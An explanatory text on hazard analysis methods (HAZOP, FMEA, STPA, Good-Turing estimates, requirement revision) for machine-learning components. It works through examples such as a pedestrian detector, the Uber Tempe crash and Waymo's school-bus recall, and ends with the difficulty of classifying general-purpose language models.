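A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured search for hazards that began in the chemical industry. It assumes that dangerous events come from deviations from what the designers or operators intended, as *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) explains. A team of experts from several disciplines goes through the design with guide words, which are much like the prompt words in a HARA. Guide words applied to the pedestrian detector's output could give the following results.

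| Guide word | Deviation | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|
| No | No box for a pedestrian in the car's path | Drives on |
| More | A box where there is only a poster | Brakes hard on a clear road |
| Late | The box appears half a second late | Starts braking 7 metres too late at 50 km/h |
| Part of | Boxes for two of the three people in a group | Stops too late if the third person is the nearest |
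| Other than | The box is a metre to one side | Treats a person in its path as standing on the pavement |

The team can also apply the guide words to the scene. "Less" light gives dusk, and "part of" a pedestrian gives someone half hidden by an umbrella. If the team describes a scene by ten features, such as light, clothing and road surface, and applies seven guide words to each, the 70 single deviations take about a day at five minutes each. But in the running example the umbrella mattered only at dusk, so the team would also have to check combinations to find that hazard. There are 2,205 pairs of deviations in different features and 41,160 triples, and the triples alone would take about 3,400 hours.

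HAZOP covers the detector's outputs well but their causes poorly. Analysts can only apply guide words to features they have listed, and the network may react to a feature that no person would consider relevant, such as the pattern of a coat.

### Failure modes of the parts and of the training

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts start from the parts and list what each one has to do, how it could fail and what would follow. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes FMEA as a long-standing reliability method that engineers have used on projects such as the space shuttle.

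The method still works for the emergency brake's hardware, with failures such as a dirty lens, a frozen image or a flipped bit in the memory of the chip that runs the network. It does not work inside the network, because a single weight has no task of its own to fail at. Analysts have to treat the whole network as one part, whose failure modes are the missed, false, late and misplaced boxes that HAZOP already identified.

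TR 5469 recommends fault models, which are simplified descriptions of how things go wrong, and notes that analysts who apply a fault model to every element achieve completeness at that model's level of abstraction. For the pedestrian detector, the fault "misses a pedestrian" covers every possible miss, but it is too general to help the team decide which images to collect and which tests to run. Those decisions require specific cases, such as a man behind an umbrella, and no list of such cases is complete. FMEA teams also commonly score how likely each failure mode is, and a single score for "misses a pedestrian" would hide the difference in likelihood between daylight and dusk.

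A process FMEA examines the steps by which people make a product. TR 5469 suggests it for offline training, to find sources of bias and limitation, and also mentions a variant for perception systems that classify objects. Some invented entries for the detector show what it can reveal:

| Step | Possible failure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting images | All the recordings come from one dry summer | The detector misses people in rain capes |
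| Labelling | The instructions don't mention people behind glass | It misses people in bus shelters |
| Dividing the images | Consecutive images of one person go into both the training set and the test set | Test results look too good |
| Converting the network for the car's chip | The conversion rounds the weights too coarsely | It misses distant pedestrians that the original network found |

Process FMEA is probably the most practical of the methods for a learned component, because the team already knows the short list of steps and developers can correct many of these mistakes before the car exists. But a careful process can still produce a network that fails to detect someone, and the first row helps with umbrellas only if somebody asks what else the summer recordings lack.

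TR 5469 also links the data to the hazard analysis. For each scenario the analysts have identified, developers check whether the data include it and whether the test data cover enough of its reasonable variations. They also check whether the results stay stable when the input changes slightly. These checks don't help with scenarios the analysts overlooked. For those, TR 5469 points to real-world tests, which are expensive and sometimes dangerous but can uncover hazards missing from the HARA.

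### Unsafe control without broken parts

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and look for unsafe control actions. A control action can be unsafe because it is missing, comes when it shouldn't, comes too early or too late, or stops too soon or lasts too long. The analysts then ask why each unsafe action might happen and write constraints to prevent it.

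In the car, both the driver and the braking software control the brakes. One unsafe action is to release them before the car has stopped. Suppose the software is designed to release the brakes whenever the driver accelerates, so that the driver can always override it. The software brakes for a pedestrian, the startled driver presses the accelerator by mistake, and the software releases the brakes. An FMEA of the parts could easily miss this case, because the detector found the pedestrian, the software met its specification and nothing broke.

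STPA is less helpful with the detector itself. Analysts can write down "the software does not brake because the detector has not reported the pedestrian", but they still have to find out why. Unlike FMEA, STPA also doesn't deal with likelihood, so a team needs another way to decide which scenarios to work on first.

### A drone in the wind

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The trained program can turn sensor readings directly into commands, with no separate navigation or avoidance modules for analysts to put in a control diagram. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the task into phases and uses experiments to look for unsafe actions.

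Their example is a simulated drone that delivers parcels in a forest and must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. They trained it for 20 million time steps, divided the mission into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, and reported results for obstacle avoidance. In still air, the drone got past a single tree in all 20 runs, and its success rate stayed at 100% in a light breeze of 2.25 m/s. It fell to 95% at 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%. They attributed the failures mainly to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength and concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s, with obstacles like those in training.

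The data don't support that conclusion. The study defines coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle as a hazard, and the drone did so even with one tree and no wind. Also, at 95% confidence, 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%, and one failure in 20 runs is compatible with a rate of up to 22%.

The experiment also measured a weakness more than it discovered one, because Senczyszyn and colleagues took wind from a list of disturbances they had drawn up in advance, which also included sensor noise, fog and moving obstacles. Some of the failures may be unrelated to learning, since a small drone might not cope with an 18 m/s wind under any controller. The researchers added wind to the training, and a penalty for passing too close, but did not report whether these changes helped. They acknowledge that such testing can miss rare cases and that real flights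 may reveal failures that a simulation cannot reproduce.

A similar search could still help with the pedestrian detector. At one second per simulated scene, a computer could test all 41,160 triples in less than 12 hours. The search would cover only the ten listed features, but it would find combinations that people in a workshop would not have time to discuss.

### A robot that holds patients still

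MammoBot is a prototype with two robotic arms that supports patients with little upper-body strength during a breast X-ray. Staff can't do this themselves because of the radiation. The system estimates the patient's posture from thermal camera images. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed the design at an early stage with the help of radiographers, roboticists and patient representatives.

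The researchers drew the procedure as a diagram with eight main steps. They then used SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer systems, to check whether each action could be missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. They used STPA only for mistakes by radiographers and patients, such as triggering the X-ray before the posture is stable. As a result, they tightened all 19 original requirements and added eight. They attribute 13 of the 27 to SHARD alone, seven to STPA alone and seven to both. These counts do not show which method is better, because the researchers divided the work between them.

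Many of the hazards came from timing and misunderstanding rather than from broken parts. One new requirement is that the X-ray stays locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms.

The analysis has much less detail on why the posture estimate might be wrong. It lists misclassification, a blocked view and poor lighting as possible causes. Misclassification only restates the error. Poor lighting is an odd choice because the system uses thermal cameras, and a nearby radiator or a thick dressing gown would seem more likely to cause errors. These generic entries suggest that the guide words prompted the analysts to record that the estimate could be wrong but gave them little help in finding out when.

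MammoBot's designers can partly manage without knowing every failure mode, because the robot can stop and wait until somebody confirms the posture. The emergency brake cannot wait, because it has only a few tenths of a second to act. Stefanakos and colleagues base their results on a model of the procedure and on expert opinion, so it is not yet known whether the new requirements make patients safer.

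### Which method finds more?

No published experiment appears to have compared these methods on a learned component. The closest is *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016), in which 21 students applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and a traffic collision avoidance system. The students identified more distinct software safety requirements with STPA, but it took inexperienced analysts longer. All three systems were conventional, and identifying more requirements does not necessarily prevent more accidents.

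*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) starts from HAZOP because it is relatively easy to carry out and explain, whereas *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes STPA as arguably more effective for complex systems with learned components. A fair test would be to train a detector with several deliberate weaknesses, give each team of analysts a different method, and count how many weaknesses each team predicts. Without such a test, there is little reason to rely on one method alone.

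### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 assumes that developers' lists of scenarios will be incomplete. It divides scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An adult crosses in daylight, and the tests show that the car stops | The team knows that the detector misses people behind umbrellas at dusk |
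| Unknown | Nobody has considered a person on stilts, but the detector would find one | Nobody has considered a man carrying a door, and the detector would miss him |

Developers try to shrink both hazardous groups. If they discover the man with the door, through analysis or on the road, his case becomes known, and they can change the detector or the ODD to make it safe. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes this as a loop that keeps enlarging the catalogue of scenarios. With a learned component, a scenario can also go from safe to hazardous. If retraining on umbrellas makes the detector miss people with prams, the team won't know unless it repeats its old tests.

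Software can help with the search. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) uses a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how scene conditions and detection errors depend on one another. Statistical tests flag scenes that may contain an unknown triggering condition, and experts examined only those, about 3% of the test scenes. Adding heavy traffic to the model as a condition for missed objects reduced the number of flagged scenes by about a quarter, and adding objects that hide one another reduced it by about half. The method can only find conditions that occur in the recordings, so it would not have found the man with the door unless the recordings included a similar scene.

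The loop works well if a few conditions cause most of the failures. Suppose a single condition makes the detector fail in one encounter in 1,000. It appears about ten times in 10,000 encounters, and fixing it removes the risk. Now suppose the same total risk comes from 1,000 different conditions, each with a probability of one in a million per encounter. About ten of them appear in 10,000 encounters, once each, and if the team fixes all ten, 99% of the risk remains. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* calls this kind of distribution a "heavy tail" and warns that it may cost too much to find enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios before release, even when all the evidence about known hazards looks good.

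### Estimating how much is still unknown

Developers can estimate how often new triggering conditions will turn up, even though they can't tell what the conditions will be. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the number of things that an observer has seen exactly once. Suppose a team examines 10,000 independent, representative encounters and finds 12 triggering conditions that each appear in exactly one of them. The estimated share of future encounters that will show a new condition is

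f₁ / n = 12 / 10,000 = 0.12%

where f₁ is the number of conditions seen once and n the number of encounters. To see why, imagine that the team removes one encounter at random and asks whether it shows a condition that is absent from the other 9,999. This is true of exactly 12 of the 10,000 encounters. The next encounter on the road is in much the same position as the one the team removed. In symbols, if condition *i* has probability pᵢ, the expected value of f₁/n is

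Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

which is the expected share of encounters with a condition that n − 1 earlier encounters did not show. The team doesn't need to know how many conditions exist.

At a rate of 0.12%, about one encounter in 830 involves a condition not seen before. If the driverless car failed in all of these encounters, they alone would produce 120 times its target failure rate of one in 100,000 encounters. The 0.12% is only approximate, since chance could easily have produced 7 or 18 conditions seen exactly once instead of 12. If the team had seen no condition exactly once, the estimate would be zero, which would be no more believable than a zero error rate after a short test. The 3/p rule gives a more cautious bound.

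The assumption of independence often fails. If the 10,000 samples are consecutive images from a few drives, the same man with an umbrella may appear in 50 of them. Almost no condition then appears exactly once, and the estimate falls close to zero even though the team has seen few of the conditions that exist. Conditions also occur together, as rain and umbrellas do. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists such dependencies as a challenge and states that a completely new approach is needed to estimate how likely triggering conditions are from existing traffic, crash and weather data.

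Even with plentiful data, the estimate can be too low. *Forking* (2026) used a Good-Turing formula to predict how often known word sequences in a text would continue in a way that had not occurred before. The predictions were 86% to 94% of the measured values, partly because words in natural text aren't independent either.

The estimate also depends on what counts as one condition. If the team decides that "umbrella at dusk" and "rain hood at dusk" are both cases of "hidden outline at dusk", two conditions seen once each become one condition seen twice, and the estimate drops from 0.12% to 0.10%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows how strong this effect can be. The researchers sorted recordings from body-worn motion sensors into 14 activities, then divided the activities by sensor angle and intensity of movement into 44 and finally 78 states. The share of the data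 in states with few samples grew each time. With an even finer division, about 95% of the data lay in states with fewer than five samples.

They found the same 95% in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis and took this as a sign that their method is general. A simpler explanation is that almost any small sample gives such a result if divided finely enough. Their public sensor data also come from only two people, in five-second windows that each overlap the next by half, so the samples are far from independent. They present the measure as a Good-Turing estimate but calculate their results from observed frequencies. This assigns zero probability to unobserved states, whose probability is what Good and Turing's method is meant to estimate.

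The emergency brake's test drives, made in one city in summer, also do not represent winter elsewhere. The estimate applies only to one fixed detector, so once the team retrains it to deal with the 12 conditions, the new detector may have other weaknesses and the team has to start counting again. The estimate is most useful as a warning, because a high value shows that the search should go on, but a low value is reassuring only if the samples were independent and representative.

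### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The car was travelling at 45 mph, and its operator was watching a television show on her phone. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 100 metres away. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and it never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. It was designed not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe, and it relied on the operator to take over. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

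There was no crosswalk at that spot, and the news site Smart Cities Dive reports that Uber had not programmed the system to react to jaywalkers. *Blind Spot*, another secondary account, adds that the system reset its tracking each time it changed her label. It therefore kept losing the record of her movement, which would have shown that she was walking into the car's path.

Better analysis before the design would very probably have revealed the missing scenario, a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Anyone who applies "other than" to "a pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk" finds it within minutes. Local people had foreseen it too, as four signs on the central reservation told pedestrians not to cross there, next to brickwork that looked like a path. In a one-day count after the crash, the city recorded 66 pedestrians along that stretch, although a concert nearby may have raised the number.

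An STPA could have shown how little protection was left. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking and reduced the crew from two people to one, so the response in the last 1.2 seconds depended on a single operator. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay, it would have hit the woman at less than 20 mph.

Analysts could have foreseen that the label might be wrong or might change, because that is a deviation at the output. They didn't need to predict the exact sequence of labels, which would hardly have been possible. A requirement to slow down for any object moving into the car's path, whatever its label, would have covered the woman. The Tempe case differs from that of the man behind the umbrella because the sensors had found her in time and the mistake lay largely in what the designers expected pedestrians to do.

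All this is easier to see in hindsight; before the crash, a pedestrian outside a crosswalk would have been one line in a long table, and somebody would have had to act on it. The NTSB found that Uber's test unit lacked risk assessment mechanisms and staff with safety management backgrounds, and that it did not adequately manage the risk it had anticipated from the system's functional limitations. Fortune (2019) reports that the unit had no formal safety plan. A better analysis method would have made little difference in a company that wasn't assessing risks systematically. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, but by then the company knew which scenario the software had to handle.

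## When must a classification be redone?

A team that learns about the man carrying a door has to decide how much of its earlier work to revisit. Phase 15 of IEC 61508, modification and retrofit, covers such changes, and from it engineers return to whichever earlier phase the change affects. The IET advises them to do an impact analysis first, to work out how the change affects functional safety. This applies to modifications during development as well as upgrades in service.

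Much of the classification is provisional, although severity rarely needs revision. When engineers require a detector to find 99% of pedestrians at 30 metres, they may not know whether any network can do it until developers have trained and tested one, whereas they usually know that somebody can build a valve that opens in 2 seconds. The network's error rate also depends on surroundings that nobody controls.

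### What each event reopens

| Event | What may change | What normally stands |
|---|---|---|
| Training shows that the detector cannot meet a requirement | The requirement, the ODD or the design around the detector; the usage level, if another system takes over | The hazard list, and the ASIL unless the ODD changes |
| The ODD widens | The hazard list, the ASIL (through exposure and controllability) and the requirements | The usage level |
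| Developers retrain the network | The test results, which they have to produce again | The hazard list, ASIL, usage level and requirements |
| The world drifts away from the training data | The data requirements, and the ASIL if a rare situation becomes common | The usage level, and usually the hazard list |
| Drivers or sensors reveal a new triggering condition | The requirements and the data, and the ASIL if the condition undermines an exposure or controllability class | The usage level, and the hazard list if it already includes the resulting event |

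Retraining requires the least reclassification, as long as it happens offline. If the developers let the detector keep learning while it is in use on the road, they would violate the limit TR 5469 sets for level A1.

Drift can make a detector inadequate even if nobody has changed it. Suppose people on electric scooters make up one encounter in 1,000, and the driverless car fails in one in 500 of those encounters. These failures add 2 × 10⁻⁶ to the probability of failure, a fifth of the target of 10⁻⁵. If scooters become popular and make up one encounter in 50, the same failure rate adds 4 × 10⁻⁵, four times the whole target. Skoglund and colleagues therefore want in-service monitoring to check continuously that the assumptions made during training still hold.

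A new triggering condition usually leads to an event that the analysts have already listed, such as a missed pedestrian, but not always. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns driverless Waymo taxis that may slow down but not stop when they detect a flooded lane on a faster road. The car could then lose control in the water, so a team with a similar car would have to check whether its hazard list includes loss of control as well as collisions.

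### Feedback from training to the safety concept

ISO/PAS 8800 allows developers to adjust AI safety requirements when the AI system cannot meet them, both during development and in operation. Skoglund and colleagues give three possible reasons: suitable data are hard to find, the model does not generalise to new operating conditions, or there is too little evidence that the model complies, even though it may be good enough.

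Engineers should adjust the safety concept of the surrounding system as well as the AI system. They can restrict the operating conditions, add a different kind of sensor or algorithm, or build in redundancy.

Suppose the pedestrian detector finds only 97% of pedestrians at 30 metres instead of the required 99%. If the team lowers the requirement to 97%, the car misses three times as many people as the original requirement allowed. If the team lowers the car's top speed from 50 to 40 km/h, the car needs only about 19 metres to react and stop. A child 90 centimetres tall is 45 pixels high in an image from 20 metres away, compared with 30 pixels from 30 metres, so the detector may well find 99% of pedestrians at that distance. Lowering the speed makes the requirement on the detector easier to meet without changing the safety goal or the 99%.

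### Dynamic risk assessment

The IET proposes a "dynamic risk assessment" for AI components, alongside regular monitoring, feedback and adjustment. It compares an AI component to a job on a building site. An assessor may have rated the job months ago, but the risk depends on the conditions on the day, so a supervisor may give a "toolbox talk" about the current situation just before work starts.

The carmaker could check every week whether the assumptions in its hazard analysis of the emergency brake still hold. It might look at the weather, the share of images that the monitor flags as unfamiliar, and drivers' reports. If snow fell in a city whose winters were missing from the training data, the carmaker could switch off the emergency brake there and tell the drivers.

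The analogy is weaker for a fleet of cars, because a supervisor can see wet scaffolding before anyone climbs it, whereas a carmaker mostly learns about conditions after its cars have driven in them. A pedestrian the car missed may not appear in the data unless another sensor detected the person or the driver noticed them. The IET's proposal also doesn't specify how large a change should trigger action or who decides, so a company would have to settle both in advance.

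### Adding unlit roads at night

The invented brake's ODD covers speeds up to 50 km/h, in daylight or on streets lit to at least 5 lux. Suppose the carmaker wants to add unlit roads.

The two hazardous events, missed pedestrians and needless braking, stay on the list, but the team adds new situations in which they could occur, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes, oncoming headlights that dazzle the camera, or a reflective sign that resembles a person in a safety vest. If the engineers also let the software switch on the main beam to help the camera, they create a new hazardous event, because the car could dazzle an oncoming driver.

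The team rated a missed pedestrian on a town street, with a driver on board, as S3, E3 and C2, which gives ASIL B. Pedestrians are rarer on unlit roads, perhaps E2, but the driver also sees them late, so C3 is more realistic. The class numbers still add up to 8, so the rating stays at ASIL B. In a region where people walk home along dark lanes every evening, E3 would be the better class, and the rating would rise to ASIL C. Needless braking stays at ASIL C because its exposure and controllability classes are already the highest.

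The usage level remains A1 because the car still brakes on the detector's output. The technology class needs review because the team justified class II by naming methods for each property, and some of these may not work in the dark. For example, labellers cannot draw boxes around pedestrians they cannot see in the image. A thermal camera recording the same scene could show them where the pedestrians are.

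For the driverless version, the team can calculate how well the detector must work on unlit roads. In the earlier invented breakdown by light and weather, the probability of failure was 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter, against a target of 10⁻⁵. Suppose the car still has one encounter in 100 hours, and 5% of these now happen on unlit roads. The other 95% contribute 7.3 × 10⁻⁶, which leaves 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. The permitted probability of failure on an unlit road is therefore

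2.7 × 10⁻⁶ / 0.05 = 5.4 × 10⁻⁵

or about one encounter in 19,000. By the 3/p rule, the team would need about 56,000 night-time encounters without a failure to show this directly. It also has to repeat its daylight tests, since retraining can make the detector worse by day.

Unlit roads are often country roads, so the carmaker may soon ask for 80 km/h as well. The car would then need about 63 metres to react and stop. At that distance, the small child is 14 pixels high by day or night, less than half the required minimum. The higher speed requires a different camera, so the team should analyse it as a separate change.

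### Waymo's cars and the school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm, and all 50 states require other vehicles to stop. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi with no one on board to supervise it drove around such a bus in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the agency's investigation, the car came from a side street and stopped at first. It then turned across the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove past the extended stop arm on the other side.

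Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. The cars already had features to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 citations to the fault, but no collisions.

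The fault appeared only when the prediction software was used with a feature that relied on its predictions. An analysis of the prediction software alone might have found that it had improved, so an impact analysis has to include everything that depends on the changed component. The recall report doesn't specify whether the prediction software uses machine learning, but a team that retrains a detector faces the same problem.

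Ordinary release tests could easily have missed it too. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's safety chief as referring to "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If there were 2,000 a week, 12 citations in about seven weeks would be roughly one per 1,200 encounters. At that rate, a test with 300 encounters would have had a 78% chance of showing no violations. The true violation rate was probably higher, since not every violation leads to a citation.

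Waymo also told NHTSA that the sensors that detect pedestrians kept working while the cars passed the buses. That reduces the risk but does not replace stopping, because a stop arm is meant to keep cars away from children who might run into the road. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car, even though, according to Waymo, the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. No school bus seems to have been involved.

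### After the remedy

Violations continued after the update. The school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo on 20 November to stop driving while school buses were picking up or dropping off children, and Waymo refused, according to *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (CBS News, 2025). The district had counted 20 violations by 1 December. Waymo tested its software on the district's buses that month. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the count was 24 by 20 January.

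One of the later cases may have had a different cause. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

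On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The update may still have lowered the incident rate, since the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and more incidents could occur afterwards simply because that period was longer. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The inquiry was still open in early December.

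### A missing requirement or an unmet one?

Waymo's cars evidently had a requirement to stop for school buses, because they often did. They also had a requirement not to hold up priority vehicles. The remedy suggests that a rule for choosing between the two was missing or wrong, since the new software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over waiting for the bus. On this reading, the flaw existed before August 2025 but did no harm until the new predictions exposed it.

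Waymo may also have had the right rule in writing and violated it with the August release. The recall report describes how the cars behaved but does not quote any requirement. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for its criteria for driving on despite a stopped school bus and for the role of remote assistance. Those criteria would show whether Waymo had the rule. The public documents suggest that a rule of priority was missing, but they do not prove it.

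The January case is just as unresolved. If the assistant misread the picture, a person failed to meet an existing requirement. But perhaps one "no" from the assistant should not have been enough to let the car pass an extended stop arm, in which case a requirement was missing. Either way, the hazardous event is still passing a bus while children board, so its classification can stand. The team does have to add the remote assistant to its list of causes.

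### Lowering the requirement until the model passes

If developers are allowed to adjust a requirement that the model cannot meet, they could keep adjusting it until the model passes, even while acting in good faith. SMIRK's developers confirmed by experiment that their 93% accuracy target suited the system, and each small reduction of such a target can look reasonable on its own.

The most useful safeguard is to keep the safety goal fixed and ask what compensates for a weaker requirement on the AI. The lower top speed does compensate, whereas changing 99% to 97% only weakens the requirement. Skoglund and colleagues also describe a root-cause analysis after a failed test, which may lead to changes in the requirements, the model, the data or the development process. A team that does this analysis first has to show that the requirement was at fault before changing it.

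For changes to a model, the IET suggests automated regression tests against the "original pass criteria". This prevents a team from relaxing the criteria each time it retrains, but repeated attempts can still let an inadequate model pass by chance. Suppose a detector passes a test if it misses at most one of 100 pedestrians. A detector with a true miss rate of 2%, twice what the requirement allows, has about a 40% chance of passing. If the developers make changes that don't affect the miss rate and test each version on 100 new pedestrians, the chance of passing at least once in three attempts is about 79%. They should therefore report failed attempts too.

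An independent assessor can check these records if they exist. NHTSA's letter to Waymo shows what they might contain. The agency asked for the date of every relevant design change since March 2020, the reason for it, and the software versions before and after. It also asked about changes planned for the next 120 days.

People outside the company may also want a say in whether the cars keep driving in the meantime. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks whether they should take part in decisions to suspend service, and how anyone can trust a company's claim that it has fixed a problem. Waymo's internal board decided to recall the software after reviewing the problem, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Comparison with human drivers is a recognised basis for accepting risk, but a company that chooses its comparison after a failure can choose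 one that makes the risk look acceptable.

Some requirements are stricter than the risk justifies, so a complete ban on weakening requirements would go too far. It would also give developers a reason to set lenient figures at the start, when there are no test results to make anyone suspicious. Deriving the first figure from a risk target, as BMW's framework does, makes it harder to set a lenient one.

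## Can a general-purpose model be classified in this way?

Engineers can derive a figure for the pedestrian detector from a risk target because the detector has a stated function and an ODD, and is part of a car, a physical system whose hazards they can list. A large language model has none of these on its own. It is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and people use the same model to translate letters, write programs and answer medical questions. Predicting text is a function of a kind, but it doesn't specify what the text is for. The model has no ODD because developers offer it for almost any subject, and it has no moving or pressurised parts that could hurt anyone.

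A team attempting a HARA could list "gives a wrong answer" as a malfunction, but it would have no particular situation to combine it with. A wrong birth date for a composer is S0, while a wrong dose of insulin may be S3. If the team always assumed the worst situation, every language model would get the same strict rating, even one used only to write birthday cards.

A technical report on machinery from ISO (2021) has a similar restriction. It explains how to consider machine learning in a machine's risk assessment, but only for applications that stay within specific limits.

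### Khlaaf's operational domain

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes a way to supply the missing domain. She first separates safety from alignment, which means designing an AI system so that its goals and behaviour match human values. She treats alignment as a kind of system requirement, because it describes what somebody wants the system to do. Safety concerns harm to others, which can occur even when the system meets that requirement.

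In Khlaaf's example, an automated car must move into the correct lane before a turn. Under a separate safety requirement, it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 m/s². A car could meet the first requirement and still cut off a cyclist. Khlaaf would require a risk assessment even if developers argued that a well-aligned car would take the cyclist into account, because a complex system built to well-meant specifications can cause harm that nobody has explored.

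She sees two limits on applying software safety methods to AI. First, analysts struggle to determine the tolerable risk of a hazardous event because they cannot quantify a learned model's new and varying failures. Second, the usual ways of gaining confidence in software, such as formal proof and comprehensive testing, do not transfer to learned models, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

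The first limit combines the problem of setting a tolerable level of risk with the harder problem of showing that the risk is below it. The tolerable level need not depend on the technology, since a death is no more acceptable if a language model caused it. The pedestrian detector's team also has to show that the risk is low enough, but it knows what counts as an encounter and a failure. Nobody can define either for a general-purpose model until somebody chooses a use.

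Khlaaf therefore asks for a separate risk assessment for each intended use. She compares this to aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design and have no standard approach for "generic" vehicles. Her version of an ODD has five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm can arise, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and assets such as data or equipment. Assessors go through combinations of these categories and record the hazards they find. One hazard she lists is that a skin cancer classifier may miss cancers in people whose skin tone is poorly represented in the training data.

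The proposal makes the task finite but still large. Its lists of eight kinds of people, 19 protected characteristics and seven assets give 1,064 combinations for a single application. At five minutes each, these would take about 89 hours, before the assessors consider the parts of the system.

Her categories also set looser boundaries than a vehicle's ODD. "Human health" covers both a reminder to drink water and a dose of insulin, so a team would have to refine the category, as she encourages, before it could assign a meaningful rating. The product must then stay within its domain. A car can measure its speed and switch a function off above 50 km/h, but a chat service often cannot determine whether a question about valve settings comes from a novelist or a plant operator.

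### The hazard analysis of Codex

Khlaaf's framework builds on an earlier analysis of Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. That analysis, *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022), adapted the severity categories of *MIL-STD-882E*. It kept death and permanent total disability in the top category, dropped the dollar thresholds, and added harms that text can cause. For example, the second category includes manipulation or radicalisation that could put several people in hospital.

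The top category also includes "direct harm", which the list of losses defines broadly enough to cover abusive text that makes someone suffer. Read literally, the table therefore rates an upsetting reply as severely as a death. This is probably unintended, but a team using the table would have to correct it.

They tested what Codex could do before they rated any hazard, because its failure modes were poorly understood. Codex could handle two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. They used these results to help estimate the probability of each hazard on a scale from A (frequent) to E (improbable). They could not always calculate probabilities because they lacked quantitative data. Three of their sample ratings show how much a hazard's rating depends on these estimates.

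| Hazard | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody uses Codex to build weapons or other safety-critical systems | 1E | 3E |
| Codex suggests code that discriminates against groups of people | 2B | 2C |
| Codex adds further defects to code that already contains bugs | 2B | 2C |

Under their criteria, 2B means operations must stop, while 2C leaves the decision to senior management. Whether the service may continue therefore depends on a single step in probability, which nobody had measured. In the first row, the controls limit how fast people can use Codex and how much code it generates. These controls could make a weapon harder to build but not less deadly, so it is odd that they lower the severity and leave the probability unchanged.

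Khlaaf later criticised the analysis for not explaining how to apply it across many applications. The third hazard shows why this is difficult, since a defect in a web shop may lose an order, while the same kind of defect in the emergency brake's program could kill someone.

### One model with several usage levels

Suppose a chemical plant installs a language model to advise operators when an alarm sounds. A conventional shutdown system works independently and provides all the risk reduction the plant requires. The model now has a function (advice on this reactor's alarms), a domain (the reactor's operating states) and a list of hazards, such as overpressure and toxic release, all of which it lacked before. Like the hydrogen forecast, it fits usage level C, because its advice can change how often the shutdown system has to act.

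The same model would get other levels elsewhere.

| Use of the model | Usage level |
|---|---|
| Advises operators, while an independent shutdown provides all the required protection | C |
| Advises operators, whose response is part of the required protection | A2 |
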